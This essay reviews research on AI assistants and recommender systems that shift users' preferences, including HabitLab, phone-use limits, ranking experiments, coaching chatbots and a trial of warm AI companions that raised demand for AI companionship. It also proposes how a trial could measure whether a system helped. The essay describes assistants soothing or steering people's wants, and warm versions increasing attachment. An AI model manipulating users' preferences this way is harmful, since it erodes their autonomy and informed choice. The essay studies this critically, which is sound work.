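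Even if the voter welcomes the change and would have agreed to it beforehand, his consent can't settle whether a company may move voters, because the election also decides how everyone else is governed. A shift too small to matter to him could also matter across the electorate. If a feed moved one voter in 200 from one party to the other, in an electorate of 40 million, it would change the margin by 400,000 votes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their problem becomes harder when many people's preferences affect one another, but their conditions cover one person at a time. An assistant may still legitimately help a voter who asks for the best arguments on each side, because he chooses the process and it doesn't favour a result that the company has picked.

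### When an earlier instruction should bind

Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. People have long used such arrangements to resist temptation. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Kanwal and Tran allow systems to offer these commitment mechanisms because they can help people make daily choices that match their deeper commitments.

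Ammann's account leads to conflicting conclusions about binding instructions. Alice determined the process when she gave the instruction, but now she wants to change course and the assistant won't let her. Meta-preferences are more helpful, because the assistant can ask whether she still wishes to be healthy and keep refusing only if she does.

She may not answer reliably while she is hungry, but a delay can help. Suppose that 80% of such requests come from cravings and 20% from a real change of mind, and that one craving in ten lasts until the next day, while 95% of real changes do. If Alice repeats her request the next day, the chance that she has really changed her mind rises from 20% to

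(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 70%

A repeated request on the third day would raise the probability to about 96% if each day were independent, but cravings tend to return, so it would actually be lower. The assistant could therefore agree to cancel the instruction after a day or two, without ordering any food in the meantime. That would protect Alice from most cravings, and if she had really changed her mind, she would only have to wait a short time.

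The assistant has more reason to hold Alice to an instruction if she gave it calmly, knew what it would involve and predicted the kind of request she is now making. It has less reason if her circumstances have changed in a way she didn't foresee, such as good news from her doctor. It also matters how much a refusal would restrict her. If the assistant only refuses to help her get a burger, she can buy one elsewhere, but locking her bank account would require much clearer consent. She should be able to set an end date for any binding instruction.

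A delay doesn't help if the assistant soothed Alice into changing her mind, because she would repeat her request every day while soothed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes of preference but might ignore illegitimate ones, and that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. For example, someone whose moral judgements shift gradually may still be working out what they think, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. If the assistant has good reason to think that its own soothing changed Alice's mind, it shouldn't treat her contentment as permission to drop her instruction. It should tell her what it did, show her what she originally asked for, and suggest that she talk to her doctor or a friend before deciding. If she still wants the burger after that, refusing her indefinitely would be hard to defend, because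 the assistant would be making her live by a wish she had considered and given up.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote covered subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It forbids these if they materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

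These rules would apply to Elsa's cult if it used an AI system and did serious harm, and they would still let the smoker's assistant give the help she asked for. But they cover distorted behaviour and significant harm, not which changes of preference are acceptable or which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve. Even if Alice's health suffered significantly, a regulator would have to show that an assistant that told her only the truth had used a forbidden technique. It would be equally hard to show that a feed had significantly harmed a voter by selecting true stories. And a music company could probably comply with Article 5 while gradually moving millions of listeners towards whichever songs cost it the least.

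## What happened when systems tried to help people change

HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook, is a real counterpart to Alice's instruction to refuse her fast food. Users choose the sites, and HabitLab intervenes when they visit them. An easy intervention displays a timer, a medium one makes the user set a time limit for the visit, and a hard one closes the tab when a countdown ends. Harder interventions save more time. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) reports that a typical Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 seconds with a hard one.

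### Users who kept postponing their own plan

Most of 8,372 users asked for some intervention when they installed HabitLab, usually an easy one. When they later opened one of their chosen sites, HabitLab asked how demanding the intervention should be for that visit. Kovacs and colleagues followed 1,240 people through their first 200 answers. Many tried several levels at first and then gradually moved to easier ones. By the 200th answer, 73% chose no intervention.

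In a later study, 644 users could also choose whether HabitLab should ask again at the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. Their latest choice applied until then, so users who had lost interest could avoid both interventions and questions for a week with one click. Users most often chose to have no intervention now and be asked again at the next visit. Those who had fallen into this pattern only occasionally went back to a harder setting.

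An app that treated these choices as preferences would infer that the users no longer wanted help, and it would predict their behaviour well. In a simulation where HabitLab prompted users at most once a week, predicting that they would repeat their previous answer was correct 92.8% of the time. But users gave every answer just after opening a site they wanted to avoid. Two hundred such answers are strong evidence of what a person chooses when tempted, but much weaker evidence that they have dropped the goal. The same would be true if Alice repeated her order every day.

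Kovacs and colleagues suspect that users give in for the moment but want to keep believing that they will return to their plan. Other explanations also fit. Someone may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline that has since passed, or found that the interventions had stopped working and were only a distraction. Some users may value the question as a reminder, although visits were no shorter when it appeared. The request to be asked again suggests that many users still had the goal, but it is weak evidence because it took little effort. The median time to answer the difficulty question was 1.55 seconds.

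A relaxed setting is therefore a good guide to what the user wants during this visit, but not to what they will want next month. Kovacs and colleagues suggest asking people in advance which level they will want. Asking at every visit also led more people to give up HabitLab. In a randomised test with 1,108 users, those asked on a quarter of their visits gave it up at a rate 22% lower than those asked every time.

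### Limits set a day ahead

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested daily time limits that people set in advance for their phone apps. In 2020, they recruited 1,933 American adults with Android phones and randomly gave some of them a tool for setting the limits. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. A second random assignment determined whether someone who reached a limit could get more time immediately, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

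Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced the time people spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The effect weakened only slightly, and 78% of people with the tool set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using such limits into the final weeks. In HabitLab, by contrast, most long-term users ended up with no intervention. Timing may explain part of the difference, because people could not loosen the day's limit while looking at their feed. But Allcott and colleagues also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

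The guidance may have created some of the demand for app limits. Beforehand, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and 34% were not interested at all. People may have discovered that limits were useful once they tried them, or they may have gone along with what the survey encouraged.

After three weeks, participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more. They also reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using the phone mindlessly, and a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use. The limits therefore changed behaviour in a direction participants had said they wanted, and they endorsed the result while they still had the tool. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

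Allcott and colleagues also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the comparison group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This later reduction is closer to a change of preference, since they were no longer being paid to cut back. But the effect was fading, and the last survey took place when the payments ended, so the later data cover only how much people used their phones, not what they thought about it.

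Averages also hide large differences in how much people need such help. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that those problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. 42% of participants had said they already used their phones the right amount, so a company that imposed the average reduction on everyone would override many people who had no complaint.

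### Feeds ranked by what users say they want

Usage limits change how long people spend on a feed but not what it contains. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and found that the engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. According to Pandey and Milli, who both worked on the study, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not the political tweets it chose. Ranking the same tweets by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more posts that agreed with them.

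*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives less reason to worry about such echo chambers. The feeds young adults built in this study drew about as much from across the political spectrum as an engagement feed did. Their top choices resembled the engagement ranking less closely than a random order did. People may favour their own side when judging single tweets but also consider balance when composing a whole feed.

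What someone wants from a feed can also be broader than a topic. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model scored each tweet from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values, such as caring or achievement. A user can give every value a weight w between −1 and 1, and the feed then ranks each tweet by

score = Σ w × strength of that value in the tweet

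If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a tweet rated 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 3. To test whether people could notice the difference, the researchers showed 141 people their usual feed beside the same material ranked by a value they held strongly. People identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the ranking worked as intended, but not that people preferred it. The researchers also acknowledge that people may not want their feeds to reflect their values.

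People may also need help saying what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants first described a feed in their own words. Some then answered an automated interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and how posts should be framed. They got a second version of the feed based on their answers.

*Compass* (2026) reports a study in which people used their feeds over several sessions. Some could state preferences while they browsed, and the system kept adjusting the feed in the background. The others had ordinary controls and had to leave the feed to use them. The first group felt more in control. One participant said early videos were often irrelevant but the feed was "dramatically better" by the second or third session. The group with ordinary controls saw feeds that matched their preferences less well, yet they used the controls less than twice on average.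 So a company can't assume that users who leave their settings alone are content.

In the largest recent experiment, researchers chose the goals. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal feed or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that were likely to appeal to both parties. Another added news from credible sources.

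In the pooled results for the five alternative feeds, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't detectably change. The decline in reported experience came mainly from the feed that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes.

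Participants' attitudes therefore changed slightly in a direction they had not chosen, and the people affected liked their feeds slightly less. These participants may not have wanted a researcher to reduce their political hostility, even though many people would welcome less hostility in general. Higher use also doesn't necessarily mean success, because the alternatives that raised use on X did not, taken together, improve people's experience.

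Help can also backfire when a recommender learns from people's reactions to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a campaign intended to promote social good made the platform more engaging. The campaign gave the recommender new evidence about what held people's attention, and the recommender changed their feeds accordingly. This change outlasted the campaign, so measuring only people's immediate responses would have missed the main effect.

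### Assistants as coaches

*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) randomly assigned 543 people to goal-setting chatbots with different features. Guidance and feedback led people to set better goals and make better plans for when and how to act, but neither made them more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on them. A feature that suggested goals had no effect on the main outcomes.

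*Bloom* (2025) tested four weeks of coaching for physical activity. Researchers randomly assigned 54 people to an app with a language-model coach or a version without one. Those with the coach came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for their health, but data from wearable devices did not clearly show that they were more active than the others. The trial could easily have missed a difference in activity. With 27 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, which would be a large effect for a month of coaching.

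*Bloom* suggests that better attitudes and more flexible plans may help people stay active for longer. That is possible, but a longer trial is needed to test it. If it is wrong, a coach that made someone feel better about their exercise without getting them to exercise more would resemble the assistant that soothed Alice.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

A trial that varied an assistant's warmth gives clearer evidence that an assistant can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to create five versions that differed in warmth. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. They randomly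 assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by roughly 3 points and ratings of the cold ones had risen by nearly 4. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

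Kirk and colleagues measured wanting partly by how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew faster the warmer the assistant was. But most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and being sad to lose the assistant isn't quite the same as wanting more of it.

A better measure is how much people intended to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, this was 5.8 points higher among people who had used a warm version, after adjusting for their initial answers. Because people were assigned to versions at random, the difference is good evidence that the warm version changed their preferences. A separate group who had a single conversation showed no such effect a month later.

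The extra demand brought no detectable benefit. Warm and cold versions led to almost identical emotional health after a month, and the difference in loneliness and social connection was also too small to distinguish from chance. People who had discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants grew sadder at parting while liking their assistant less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. These figures are less reliable than the averages because they depend on the direction in which each person's ratings moved. Noise alone would put some people in the group, and the approaching end of the study probably put others there.

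Developers often compare assistants by asking people to judge short conversations. In this trial, that method would have favoured warmth by 11 points and missed both the loss of appeal and the rise in demand. The moderately warm versions were the most engaging and also produced the strongest attachment, so a developer who chose the most appealing level of warmth would also have chosen the one that most increased people's desire for such companions. The trial's measures don't show whether people welcomed this new desire or would have chosen to avoid it if they had been told about it beforehand.

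### What a trial would have to measure

To show that a system helped someone towards a preference of their own, a trial needs to know what the person wanted before it began, what would have happened without the system, and what they think once its influence has ended. The four longest studies each supply some of this:

| Study | Who chose the direction of change | Comparison group | When people last judged the result |
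|---|---|---|---|
| HabitLab | Users | None for the drift towards easier settings | At each visit, by choosing again |
| Phone limits and payments | Users, with guidance | Yes | As the payments ended, with the limits still available |
| Alternative feeds | Researchers | Yes | While the feeds were still running |
| Warm and cold assistants | Researchers | Yes | At the end of the four weeks |

Suppose the reading app wants to test an assistant for people who would like to get back into long articles. The app should first record each reader's choices, how much they enjoy articles, and how much they would like to enjoy them. It should also ask which methods they would accept and what result would make them want to stop. It should ask these questions once when the reader isn't about to open the app and again when they are, because the HabitLab results suggest the answers may differ.

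The trial should record a reader's ideal and actual reading separately. If it records only the gap between them, an assistant could close the gap by persuading people to care less about reading. In the phone experiment, phone use fell, so much of the improvement probably came from changed behaviour. But a coach could produce the same score without changing behaviour.

The app would then randomly give some readers the assistant and others a version that offered similar attention without trying to change their reading. Both groups would need the same surveys, since asking people about their goals may affect them.

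People might also approve of whatever happened to them, as Deborah would have loved either child. A trial can check for this by having each reader name two changes they would welcome, such as reading more long articles or more poetry, and say which they would prefer. The assistant would then help with one, chosen at random. If readers who got their second choice were just as glad afterwards, their approval would be weak evidence that the assistant had found what they most wanted.

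After the assistant's period ends, everyone should return to the same feed, as in the proposed test of clips. Anything the assistant left behind, such as subscriptions it suggested, should be removed, because the experiment on X indicates that these can prolong a system's influence. The wait before the survey also has to be long enough for a temporary habit to fade. The effect of the phone payments fell from 19 minutes to 12 in three weeks. If it had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have reached about 2 minutes around four months after the payments stopped, so in a survey one week after they stopped, a fading habit could easily have looked like a lasting preference.

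At that point, someone with no stake in the app should show readers what they originally said and ask whether they are glad of the change. The app could also offer to restore their old settings, which would test their answers with a real choice. A reader would count as helped if they had wanted the change beforehand, had moved towards it and still endorsed it. The number that matters is

net share helped = share meeting all three conditions with the assistant − share meeting them without it

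If the shares were 30% and 20%, the assistant would have helped a net 10 readers per 100. The trial should also compare the shares of readers who moved away from their stated goal or regretted the change, because an assistant could help some people and harm others. The trial would need about 290 readers in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%.

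Recruiting enough people could be the hardest part. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants, and at that rate the app would have to start with about 330 readers per group. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 answers to their first survey but only 3,739 to their last, a rate that would require about 1,300 readers per group. The readers who leave may also be the ones who disliked the result, which would make the assistant look better than it is. Counting everyone who leaves as not helped would prevent this, but it would also misclassify some who left because they no longer needed the assistant.
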